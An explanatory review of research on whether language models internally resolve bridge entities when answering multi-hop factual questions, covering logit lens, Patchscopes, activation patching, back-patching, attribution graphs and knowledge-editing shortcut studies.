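# Do language models work out each step when they answer questions that chain facts together?

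## What it means to derive each step

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It also learns facts this way, and many of the questions people ask it require more than one of them. Researchers call these multi-hop questions. A hop is one factual step from an entity and a relation to an answer. For example, the song "Superstition" and the relation "singer" lead to Stevie Wonder. Researchers disagree about what happens inside a model when it answers these questions, especially when it must answer immediately, without writing anything down first. Some think the model resolves the hops in order, some think it skips the intermediate step, and some think both happen.

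*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A person would complete it in two hops, first working out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recalling that his mother is Lula. The song is the head entity, Lula is the answer entity, and Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt never names, is the bridge entity. A model might also take these two hops. Or it might take a shortcut, which gives the same answer by going straight from the head entity to the answer entity, if its training text mentioned "Superstition" and Lula together often enough to link them.

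Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* that a model would ideally "systematically derive each single-hop answer and culminate in the correct result". They doubt that models do this. They suspect that training text often connects the two ends of a chain directly and that models rely on that connection, and they test this by experiment. By their standard, a model derives the answer to a chain that runs from e₁ through e₂ to e₃ only if it deduces e₂ first. A jump from e₁ to e₃ does not count, and neither does a route through some other entity e₄, even if it ends at the right answer.

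Yang and colleagues write the same idea as a pair of functions. A relation r takes an entity and returns another, so r₁(e₁) = e₂ stands for singer(Superstition) = Stevie Wonder, and r₂(e₂) = e₃ stands for mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. The two-hop question is the composition

r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃

with e₂ as the bridge. To keep the functions well defined, they use only relations with a single answer or one that is much the best known. The trouble Ju and colleagues point to is that a model could store the whole composition as one relation of its own, "mother of the singer of", and never compute the inner part.

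Whether models derive each step matters for knowledge editing, which means changing a single stored fact by altering a model's weights. Ju and colleagues use the example of asking which continent will host the next Olympic Games. Suppose an engineer edits the host country from Japan to France. A model that works out the continent from the country will now answer Europe, but a model that links the Games directly to Asia will still answer Asia. The question also matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its written reasoning, because they need to know how much the model can work out without writing it down.

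### How a model gets from question to answer

The models in this debate are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. The list for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. Inside a layer, a component called attention lets each position use the hidden states of earlier positions but not later ones, and a second component then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token. One run from the first layer to the last is called a forward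 pass.

In the "Superstition" prompt, the model can't identify the singer before the position of the song's title, and it has to produce the answer at the position of the final "is". It must therefore carry a representation of Stevie Wonder, or whatever it uses in his place, from the title to the final "is".

A model stores facts in its weights, the numbers set during training. Each layer has its own weights, so a fact that one layer can supply may be missing from another. This hardly matters for a single hop, but it might for two, because the layers run once and in a fixed order. For example, if a 32-layer model identifies the singer only at layer 20, his mother's name has to come from layers 21 to 32, which may not have it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a reason why models sometimes fail a two-hop question even though they answer each hop correctly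 on its own.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on how many elementary operations Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in sequence between one written token and the next. The smallest model can perform at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662. Each operation is something like one addition or one multiplication, so even the larger limit is small. In a standard transformer the limit grows roughly with the number of layers, and *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that it has risen slowly in recent years. That paper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's present frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in depth. Even so, newer models answer some two-hop and three-hop questions without writing anything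 down, as the tests in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* show. Designs that feed hidden states back to the early layers would raise the limit a great deal.

A model can get around this limit by writing out the intermediate answer. Once it has written "Stevie Wonder", the name becomes part of the input, and the next pass starts with it at the first layer. Every layer is then available for the second hop, which has become an ordinary one-hop question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that, in a standard transformer, the results of late layers can get back to early ones only through written tokens. Reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer is called a chain of thought. Latent reasoning means combining facts internally, without writing out an intermediate answer. A model can do both at once. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that fitting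 two hops into each written step instead of one could double the depth of reasoning possible in a chain of thought of the same length.

### Three claims that often run together

Someone who reports that a model "does two-hop reasoning" may mean that it answers the combined question correctly. They may mean that an observer can find the bridge entity in its hidden states while it answers. Or they may mean that the answer causally depends on the bridge entity, so a different one would have produced a different answer. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

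Biran and colleagues use the question "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge and Yoko Ono as the answer. If a model still produces Yoko Ono when the question is shortened to "The spouse of Imagine", it links the song and the spouse closely enough that it could answer the full question correctly without identifying Lennon.

Even if Lennon does show up in the hidden state at "Imagine", the model could still be getting Yoko Ono directly from the song, without using Lennon. He may be there only because he is so closely associated with the song. Yang and colleagues allow for this. They expect a model to blend several pathways, from shallow word association to real multi-hop reasoning, and they look for signs that the two-hop pathway exists without assuming that it decides the output. Biran and colleagues found that a model can represent the bridge entity and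 still answer incorrectly. Among questions their models got wrong, they could recover the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

A model's answer can also depend on the bridge entity and still be wrong. Suppose a model identifies the singer as Stevie Wonder but retrieves the wrong name for his mother, and would have given a different wrong name if the singer had been Michael Jackson. A test that counts only right answers would miss this derivation, and it can also credit derivations that never took place.

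### Counting right answers

Raw accuracy on two-hop questions says little, because a model that lacks one of the facts has nothing to combine. So researchers ask each hop separately first and keep only the questions on which the model gets both right. That is all it means here for a model to "know" a hop. Let K be the number of questions that survive, and C the number of those on which the model also answers the combined question correctly. Then

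compositionality gap = 1 − C/K

Some papers report the success rate C/K instead. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) does this for questions such as the birthday of someone's friend, where the friend is one of 100,000 people. With that many candidates, a model is very unlikely to pick the right friend by chance.

Questions about famous people and songs offer no such protection, and both C/K and the gap give full credit for shortcuts. Latent composability is the same success rate after researchers have removed the guessable cases, and it counts only answers the model gives without writing the bridge entity. To find guessable cases, Biran and colleagues delete part of the question and see whether the right answer survives. They drop the head entity ("The spouse of the performer is"), which catches models that just name someone popular, or they drop the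 first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"), which catches direct links between head and answer. If G is the number of correctly answered questions that turn out to be guessable, then

latent composability = (C − G)/(K − G)

An invented example shows how much the correction can matter. A researcher asks a model 1,000 two-hop questions. The model knows both hops for 800 of them and answers the combined question correctly for 320 of those 800, so its success rate is 40% and its compositionality gap is 60%. But 200 of the 320 turn out to be guessable. Removing them from both the numerator and the denominator leaves 120 correct answers out of 600, or 20%.

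The lower figure is the better guide to whether the model can combine facts, but it is not a count of the answers the model derived step by step. The filter removes questions the model could have answered by a shortcut, including any it answered by going through the bridge entity. It also tests for only some kinds of guessing, so the model may have used other shortcuts on some of the remaining 120.

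### Reading and changing hidden states

To learn what happened on a particular question, researchers have to look inside the model. The simplest tool is the logit lens. It takes the step that normally turns the last hidden state into scores over the vocabulary and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W h)

Here h is the hidden state, W is the model's own output matrix, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If "Stevie" ranks high at the position of "Superstition", the bridge entity is probably present there. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the logit lens and finds strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5 of the model it studies, before the second hop begins. The lens cannot establish whether later layers use this information. It may also fail to reveal information that is present. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers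 with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B.

Patchscopes, a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), copies a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model describe its content in words. Biran and colleagues use a prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with a placeholder, whose hidden state they replace with the one they want to inspect. If the model then describes John Lennon, they conclude that the state encoded him. This works in early layers where the logit lens often fails, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. In a two-hop question, a state that encoded only the song "Imagine" might, in principle, still lead the model to describe Lennon.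 The tests in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) add to this concern, because neither Patchscopes nor a related method beat a baseline with no access to the hidden states under study.

Neither tool shows whether the answer causally depends on an internal state. Researchers test this with activation patching, which replaces an internal state with one from another run and checks whether the answer changes. For example, they could save the hidden state at "Thriller" in a question about that song's singer, insert it at "Superstition" in a question about the mother of that song's singer, and see whether the output changes from Stevie Wonder's mother to Michael Jackson's. If it does, the answer depends on something in that state. In one such test, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that the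 model completely failed to get from the bridge to the answer on combinations outside the training distribution, which suggests that the bridge was not connecting the hops in that model.

A positive result can also mislead, because the swapped state holds the song as well as the singer. A direct link from "Thriller" to Michael Jackson's mother would produce the same shift. Patching picks up only what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and its results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested. To isolate the bridge, a researcher has to find a swap that changes the singer and little else. The outcome can also depend on how researchers measure success and alter the prompt, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

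Heimersheim and Nanda also separate two directions of patching. Inserting a state from a successful run into a failing one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while inserting a state from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model can reach Yoko Ono both through Lennon and directly from the song. Restoring either route would restore the answer, but the model would still answer correctly if only one were disrupted. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that the model did not use Lennon. Some models also compensate for damage. In one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

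## The case that models resolve the hops in order

The most natural account of how a model answers a two-hop question is that it takes the same steps a person would, one after another through its layers. Asked who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is, the model would first work out in its early layers that the singer is Stevie Wonder. Attention would carry that result to the end of the prompt, and later layers would look up his mother. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, concludes that transformers "appear to implement an internal chain-of-thought spread across their depth".

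One reason to expect models to resolve the hops in order, even before looking inside them, is that chaining facts saves storage. Suppose a model has learned who sings each of 1,000 songs, and ten facts about each of 100 singers. By chaining these 2,000 facts, it can answer 10,000 two-hop questions. Without chaining, it would need 10,000 separate links from songs to answers, many of which its training text may never state. If models do chain facts, the bridge entity (the singer, in this example) should appear in the hidden states before the answer does, and changing it should change the answer. Models should also tend to fail when they finish the first hop too late.

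### Recalling the singer and using him

Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately in Llama 2, a 2023 model family, using the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The prompts were of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "stock exchange of video game's developer".

For the first hop they needed a measure of how strongly the model recalls Stevie Wonder at the point where the prompt has described him without naming him. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and took the log probability of the first token of his name:

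recall at layer l = log pₗ("Stevie")

A single score means little, so Yang and colleagues compared scores between prompts. In one comparison they changed the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", and in the other they kept the song but changed the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They counted the first hop as successful if the score for "Stevie" was higher in the original prompt, which would happen half the time by chance. The second comparison is a useful check on the first, because the song's title might raise the score for Stevie Wonder's name whatever the relation.

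The test of the second hop rests on a simple idea. If the model gets to the mother by way of Stevie Wonder, then recalling him more strongly should make its answer more like the one it gives to "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". To measure the likeness, Yang and colleagues compared the model's whole probability distribution over next tokens for the two-hop prompt, p₂, with its distribution for the one-hop prompt, p₁:

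consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is larger when one distribution predicts the other less well. Unlike with a count of right answers, a model can do well on this score even if it has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother, as long as it gives similar answers to both prompts.

They then changed the hidden state x slightly, in the direction that raises recall fastest:

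x′ = x + α ∇recall(x)

Here α is the size of the change. The second hop counted as successful if consistency began to rise as α increased from zero. A model with random weights passed about half the time, which confirmed 50% as the baseline. These are the success rates at the layer where each effect was strongest:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
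| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The evidence that Llama 2 models perform the first hop, recalling the singer, is substantial and grows with model size. The evidence for the second hop, using the singer to reach the answer, is moderate and was no stronger in a model ten times larger. In the smallest model, both hops succeeded together on 46% of prompts when the song was changed and on 38% when the relation was changed, compared with 25% expected by chance. In the largest model, the 38% figure rose to 43%, but the 46% figure did not increase.

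The averages combine types of question with very different results. In their introduction, Yang and colleagues write that up to 23% of the types show strong evidence of the full pathway, "occurring in more than 80% of the cases". In their results section, they use a lower threshold of 64%, which comes from requiring 80% for each hop (0.8 × 0.8). In the largest model, 12 of the 52 types met that threshold when the song (or its equivalent) changed, and nine when the relation changed. One type of question about national anthems met it at every model size, with rates between 66% and 82%.

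Both tests record only the direction of a change, not its size. A name that goes from extremely unlikely to very unlikely counts as recalled, and a tiny gain in consistency counts as use. To check that the recall score measured recall, Yang and colleagues put a comma after the song's title, where a writer might add the singer's name. In most middle and late layers, raising the score also made the model more likely to write the name. That supports the score as a measure of recall, but the name can still be very unlikely after the score rises.

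*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) studies 1,302 facts about who wrote which work, all of which the model Qwen2.5-7B can recall. After a one-hop prompt ending "was written by", the logit lens placed the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the works. In a two-hop prompt about where "the person who wrote" the work died, the author was in the top ten at the bridge position for at most 0.1% of the works at any layer from 8 to 26. Replacing the state at that position with the one the model forms when it reads the author's name raised accuracy on the two-hop questions from 27% to 39%. The second hop can evidently use a bridge entity in the right form, and on some questions the first hop had not supplied one. The model still got most of the questions wrong after the replacement, so a missing bridge entity was not the only problem.

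Yang and colleagues also suggest that their results may be a lower bound, because they followed one pathway through one layer at a time, and a model could spread the same computation over several layers and positions. They show that Llama 2 has a two-hop pathway that is much stronger for some kinds of question than for others, but they don't establish how many of the model's answers depend on it.

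### Where the bridge entity and the answer appear

Biran and colleagues looked directly at whether six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families resolve the hops in order. They removed guessable questions, then compared the questions a model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could answer each hop alone. They used Patchscopes at two positions, the end of the head entity ("Imagine") and the last token of the prompt. For each layer, they inserted the hidden state into the description prompt, generated three continuations for each place they inserted it, and counted an entity as present if any continuation named it.

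For correctly answered questions, the table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers that back-patching, explained below, could correct.

| Model | Layers | Bridge readable at head entity | Answer readable at last token | Corrected by patching head entity | Corrected by patching last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
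| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

In every model, John Lennon became readable at "Imagine" an average of about four to nine layers before Yoko Ono became readable at the end of the prompt. This is the order the account predicts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) shows that small models trained from scratch on artificial facts also look up bridge entities layer by layer.

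Biran and colleagues also looked for a transfer of information between the two hops. They prevented the last token from attending to the head entity over seven consecutive layers and checked whether the answer changed. Together with two other signs that information had moved, this test gave evidence of a transfer in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. However, the test cuts off everything about the song, so it would also block a shortcut from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) reports a narrower test, which altered the information about the bridge entity that had built up at the last token. This affected the final answer, so at least some of that information matters.

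Two of Biran and colleagues' results fit this account less well. Even for questions the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the head entity's position only 46% to 75% of the time. In the remaining cases, the tool may have missed it, or the model may have answered without it. Also, in three of the six models, the answer became readable at the last token at an earlier layer, on average, than the bridge entity did. In Llama 3 70B, the answer appeared there at about layer 31 and the bridge entity at about layer 35.

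This is compatible with the ordered account, because the last token might receive the necessary information about Lennon from the earlier position without ever holding a readable copy of his name. But if so, the order in which names become readable is only a rough guide to the order in which the model computes them. It is a less reliable guide for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that answers can become readable before bridge entities in these chains, even when the bridge entities are read at the head entity's position, though they don't see this in two-hop questions.

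### Sending a late result back to an early layer

If models resolve the hops in order, a model that has stored both facts should still fail when it finishes the first hop too late for the remaining layers to complete the second.

Biran and colleagues devised back-patching to test this. They run the model on a question it gets wrong and save the hidden state at one position from, say, layer 15. They then run the same question again, replacing the state at that position in layer 5 with the saved one. The result of layer 15 therefore passes through layers 6 to 15 a second time before the model answers. They don't give the model the performer's name, John Lennon, or change its weights. If the model now answers Yoko Ono, it already had most of the information it needed in the first run, but too late for the layers that could have used it.

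They tried this with different pairs of layers and counted a question as corrected if any pair produced the right answer. By that measure, back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. The highest rate came from patching the head entity in Pythia 6.9B.

The 66% figure doesn't measure the share of failures that lateness causes, because it counts a failure as corrected if patching works for any pair of an earlier and a later layer. A 40-layer model has 780 such pairs, and some could produce the right answer just by disturbing the computation, particularly where few answers are plausible, as with countries. By the same measure, back-patching kept 100% of the originally correct answers, but this means only that at least one pair preserved each answer. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not yet practical for answering questions, because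 only some patches work and nobody knows in advance which.

*Racing Thoughts* (2024) shows how much the gains from back-patching depend on the search. On a task about words with several meanings, back-patching improved the performance of Google's Gemma 2 by more than 30% when the researchers searched for a suitable pair of layers for each question. No single pair achieved that across the whole set, and patching late states into the earliest layers regularly made performance worse. The researchers suggest that different questions need different pairs. This could be because models resolve the first step at different depths on different questions, but a search that finds some pairs that work by chance could also produce the same pattern.

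In Biran and colleagues' experiment, back-patching at the last token worked best when it copied a state from an upper layer into a lower one. In all four Llama models, patching the last token corrected more failures than patching the head entity did, so the second hop may be the weaker part of the process. Running the state through the layers again could help both by giving the model more layers to finish the second hop and by giving that hop access to facts that only early layers store. Back-patching can't separate these two effects.

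*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses two-hop questions to test a knowledge-editing method that writes a new fact into a single layer. The edit worked best in an early layer when the new fact supplied the first hop, and in a late layer when the same kind of fact supplied the second. This is what one would expect if early layers carry out the first hop and late layers the second. The result doesn't depend on reading names out of hidden states or on searching for a pair that happens to work, and I consider it some of the best support for the ordered account.

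It is less clear whether models fail mainly because the bridge entity appears too late. If so, it should appear at a later layer when they answer incorrectly than when they answer correctly. It did in four of the six models, but the delay was large only in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 instead of 8.9). In the other two models, it appeared slightly earlier.

*Back Attention* (2025) takes the remedy further by adding a component that lets lower layers read the hidden states of higher ones. This improved accuracy in four pretrained models across five datasets, and it let a one-layer transformer match a two-layer one. The too-late account predicts such gains, but the paper traces many failures to a different cause, conflicting signals at the stage where the model extracts the final answer. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, late layers can promote the bridge entity so strongly that it outweighs the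 correct answer. The model has then resolved the first hop but, in effect, answers "John Lennon" when asked for his spouse. Access to higher layers seems to help with both problems, so the improvement doesn't show which one is more common.

Some evidence also challenges the broader idea that later layers build on the results of earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 and found no evidence that these models use more of their depth to combine results when a question has more hops. Skipping layers in the second half of the model also affected the output much less than the ordered account might suggest. However, they averaged their depth measures over all the tokens of an answer, which could hide what happens at the one token where the model combines the hops. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*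 (2026) restricts the test to single-token answers about family relationships, such as working out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter because she is the sister of his son John. Its results partly differ from those of Csordás and colleagues. Its stories state every fact in the prompt, though, so it tests how models combine facts but not whether the right layer stores them.

### Texas between Dallas and Austin

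The best-known evidence that models resolve the hops in order comes from a single prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes it with "Austin".

Individual neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that imitates Claude's neurons using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which maps how features influence each other and the output. They grouped related features by hand and gave each group a label, such as "Texas".

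In the graph for this prompt, the Dallas features activate the Texas features. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital. Together, these two groups make "Austin" more likely, both directly and through another group of features that promote that word. The bridge entity, Texas, comes between Dallas and Austin, as we would expect if the model resolves the hops in order.

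The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They then replaced the bridge, Texas, by suppressing its features and activating California features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. Claude answered "Sacramento". The same procedure gave "Atlanta" for Georgia, "Victoria" for British Columbia, "Beijing" for China and "Constantinople" for the Byzantine Empire.

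This is stronger evidence than finding Texas in a hidden state. It also mostly swaps only the bridge, whereas patching a whole hidden state would bring Oakland along too. The Constantinople case is especially hard to explain by memorised links, since the prompt still mentions Dallas and asks about a state. Some part of the model appears to carry out the second hop by taking whatever territory it is given and returning its capital.

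A successful swap does not establish how much the bridge entity contributed to the original answer. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one set of features and forced another on, and they had to intervene more strongly to change the output for some of the territories that are not US states. This shows that the pathway can determine the answer, but other pathways may also have contributed in the unaltered run. The graph includes direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features that bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning" in this example. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, leaves out the direct path and presents the result as combining facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The full study supports the claim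 that the model combines facts better than it supports the claim that the model does not use a memorized response.

A swap can also change the answer without producing the right one. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes similar interventions in models that process images as well as text, using pictures of national flags. Replacing the components for Denmark with those for Jamaica changed an airport code from CPH, for Copenhagen, to SIN, when the correct code was KIN, for Kingston. The answer depended on the components for the country, but the model didn't apply the second relation correctly to the new country. Across 40 questions about capitals, changing the components for the country alone could redirect the answer, and also changing those for the capital gave better control. The most convincing swaps are therefore those that produce the specific answer the new bridge entity implies,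 as with Sacramento and Constantinople.

The Dallas example does not show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku works this way. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call "existence proofs", and they warn that the selection is biased. The quarter covers prompts of every kind, including poems and arithmetic, so it is not an estimate of how many two-hop questions the model answers in two steps. A prompt that the method fails to explain is not evidence of a shortcut either. Dallas is also an easy case, because the facts are among the best known in American geography and a model has had ample opportunity to learn both hops.

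Later work makes it less likely that the Texas step is peculiar to one prompt. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested for a newer study, finds compelling evidence that models hold intermediate variables in a kind of working memory during a forward pass. But a model that can hold "Texas" in working memory may still reach many of its answers without using that memory, and a few well-chosen prompts can't show how many. Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues come closest to measuring how often models resolve the intermediate step, but they studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia, which are much weaker than the models of 2026. The flat second-hop results come from three sizes of one model family and don't show what later training has achieved.

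## The case that models skip the intermediate step

A model might also answer a multi-hop question without working out the bridge entity. Researchers had already found older question-answering systems doing something similar. HotpotQA, a popular test for those systems, has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from Wikipedia. Each question came with ten paragraphs, and in principle a system had to find the bridge entity in one paragraph and the answer in another.

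Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a system that read each paragraph on its own and so couldn't connect two of them. It scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match the correct ones, compared with about 70 for the best published system at the time. One question asked for the former name of the animal whose habitat a reserve in Congo protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal, so the system could find a name there without learning which animal the reserve protects. Min and colleagues examined 100 questions with a bridge entity by hand and found that only 27 required more than one hop. People's scores fell only from 87 to 82 when the researchers withheld one of the two paragraphs meant to be connected.

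Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, tested three multi-hop systems on the single-step questions that make up 1,000 HotpotQA questions. When a system answered the full question correctly, it still got at least one of the single-step questions wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of cases, depending on the system. Those figures count only exact matches as correct, and under a more lenient rule the range was about 38% to 49%. For example, one system correctly gave 1999 as the year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a certain Arnold Schwarzenegger film, but it named the wrong film when asked which one it was.

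These systems were given the relevant text. A language model that answers from memory has no paragraphs to search, but it may have learned the answer to the whole chain from its training text.

### A chain stored as one relation

Ju and colleagues suspect that the model takes a shortcut by storing the whole chain as one composite relation. Ordinary questions can't reveal this, because the shortcut and working through each step give the same answer as long as the facts stay the same.

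To look for such links, they used 3,000 questions from *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built for testing knowledge editing. Zhong and colleagues drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata and kept only those in which GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, could recall every fact. They then had ChatGPT phrase each chain as a question in three ways.

Ju and colleagues counted how often the starting entity and the answer of each chain appear in the same Wikipedia paragraph. More than two thirds of the pairs did so at least once, and some did so over 10,000 times. Counts from a sample of Dolma, a corpus for training language models, had a correlation of 0.74 with the Wikipedia counts. One question asks for the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO. "Twitter" and "United States of America" share a paragraph 35,435 times, so a model could plausibly answer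 without working out who the CEO is. Another question asks who is head of state of Jerry Rivers's country of citizenship. Rivers and the answer, Donald Trump, never share a paragraph, so a model would probably have to work out Rivers's nationality first.

These counts show that models have had the opportunity to learn shortcuts, but not that they use them. A paragraph can also contain both terms without stating the relation in question. "Rhode Island" and "English" appear in the same paragraph 42,754 times, but many of those paragraphs may not be about the languages people speak there.

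Ju and colleagues therefore looked inside GPT-J for neurons that are crucial to an answer. They raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. If the model goes through the hops, they reasoned, the combined question should rely on many of the neurons that the separate hops rely on. They measured the overlap as

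O = |S ∩ M| / |S|

where S is the set of crucial neurons for the single-hop questions and M is the set for the multi-hop question. (The paper calls S an intersection across the hops, but its remarks about the size of S fit a union.)

The overlap was 2.9% for pairs that co-occur more than ten times and 3.4% for the rest. When the model wrote out a chain of thought first, these figures rose to 3.5% and 3.6%. Ju and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are stronger for familiar pairs and weaker when the model reasons in writing.

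I think this evidence is weak. The differences are all below one percentage point, and one of them reverses when the threshold for counting a neuron as crucial is lowered. The overlap is also low partly because of the formula. Ju and colleagues report that S is about ten times as large as M. If S has 1,000 neurons and M has 100, the overlap can't exceed 10%, even if every neuron in M also belongs to S. They also acknowledge the doubt raised in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) about whether such neurons store knowledge at all, but reply that the neurons can still reveal how a model reaches its decisions.

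### Editing one fact and looking for the old answer

Their editing experiment tests this more directly. As in the Olympics example, where the host country changes from Japan to France, the researchers edit a fact in the model. They then confirm that the edited model gets each single hop right: France is the host, and France is in Europe. If it still answers that the Games will be in Asia, they count a shortcut failure.

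They tried three editing methods on GPT-J and on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. ROME rewrites weights in one early layer, MEMIT does so in four early layers, and MEND uses a separately trained network to change the last three layers. For each of the 3,000 cases, they asked the combined question in all three phrasings, without a chain of thought.

All three methods do badly on such questions. Zhong and colleagues had found that GPT-J answered 40.5% of their multi-hop questions correctly before editing but only 7.4% after editing with ROME, although it could recall 88% of the edited facts when asked directly. (They corrected their 3,000-case subset in September 2024, after Ju and colleagues' study, because some of its facts conflicted.)

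The table shows how often the old answer persisted in Ju and colleagues' experiment. "Frequent pairs" are those whose head and answer appear together more than ten times. The "after erasure" columns come from a second experiment, explained below.

| Model and method | Old answer, all cases | Old answer, frequent pairs | Old answer after erasure | New answer, frequent pairs | New answer after erasure |
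|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 19.0% | 25.8% | 25.4% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 14.6% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 19.2% | 25.9% | 22.1% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Llama 2, MEND | 21.0% | 31.1% | 21.5% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Llama 2, ROME | 24.1% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 17.7% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 21.6% | 29.3% | 22.1% | 17.5% | 20.1% |

The first column gives the percentage of all 3,000 cases, from 14.6% to 24.1%, in which at least one of three phrasings produced the old answer. The figure of approximately 20% in the paper's abstract is a percentage of the failures, not of all cases. Only 9% to 12% of cases produced the old answer in all three phrasings. But the 3,000 cases include many in which the model failed a single hop after the edit, and these can't count as shortcut failures. Excluding them would raise the first column's range to between 24% and 37%.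 In every setting, other wrong answers were more common than old ones.

Old answers persisted more often for frequent pairs, as the shortcut account predicts. But the models also gave the correct new answer more often for those pairs than overall, so frequent pairs may simply involve better-known entities that are easier to answer questions about. The published percentages imply that there were 1,053 frequent pairs, and that the old answer also persisted in about 12% to 20% of the other 1,947 cases. Some of those pairs may be common in training text outside Wikipedia, but it would be surprising if most were.

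Ju and colleagues next tried to erase the shortcuts. For frequent pairs, they found the neurons crucial to the combined question in all three phrasings and set them to zero. Old answers became rarer in all six settings. Correct new answers became more common in five settings, by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points, but rarer in Llama 2 with MEND, where old answers fell the most. The share of cases with a correct new answer in all three phrasings fell in five of the six settings.

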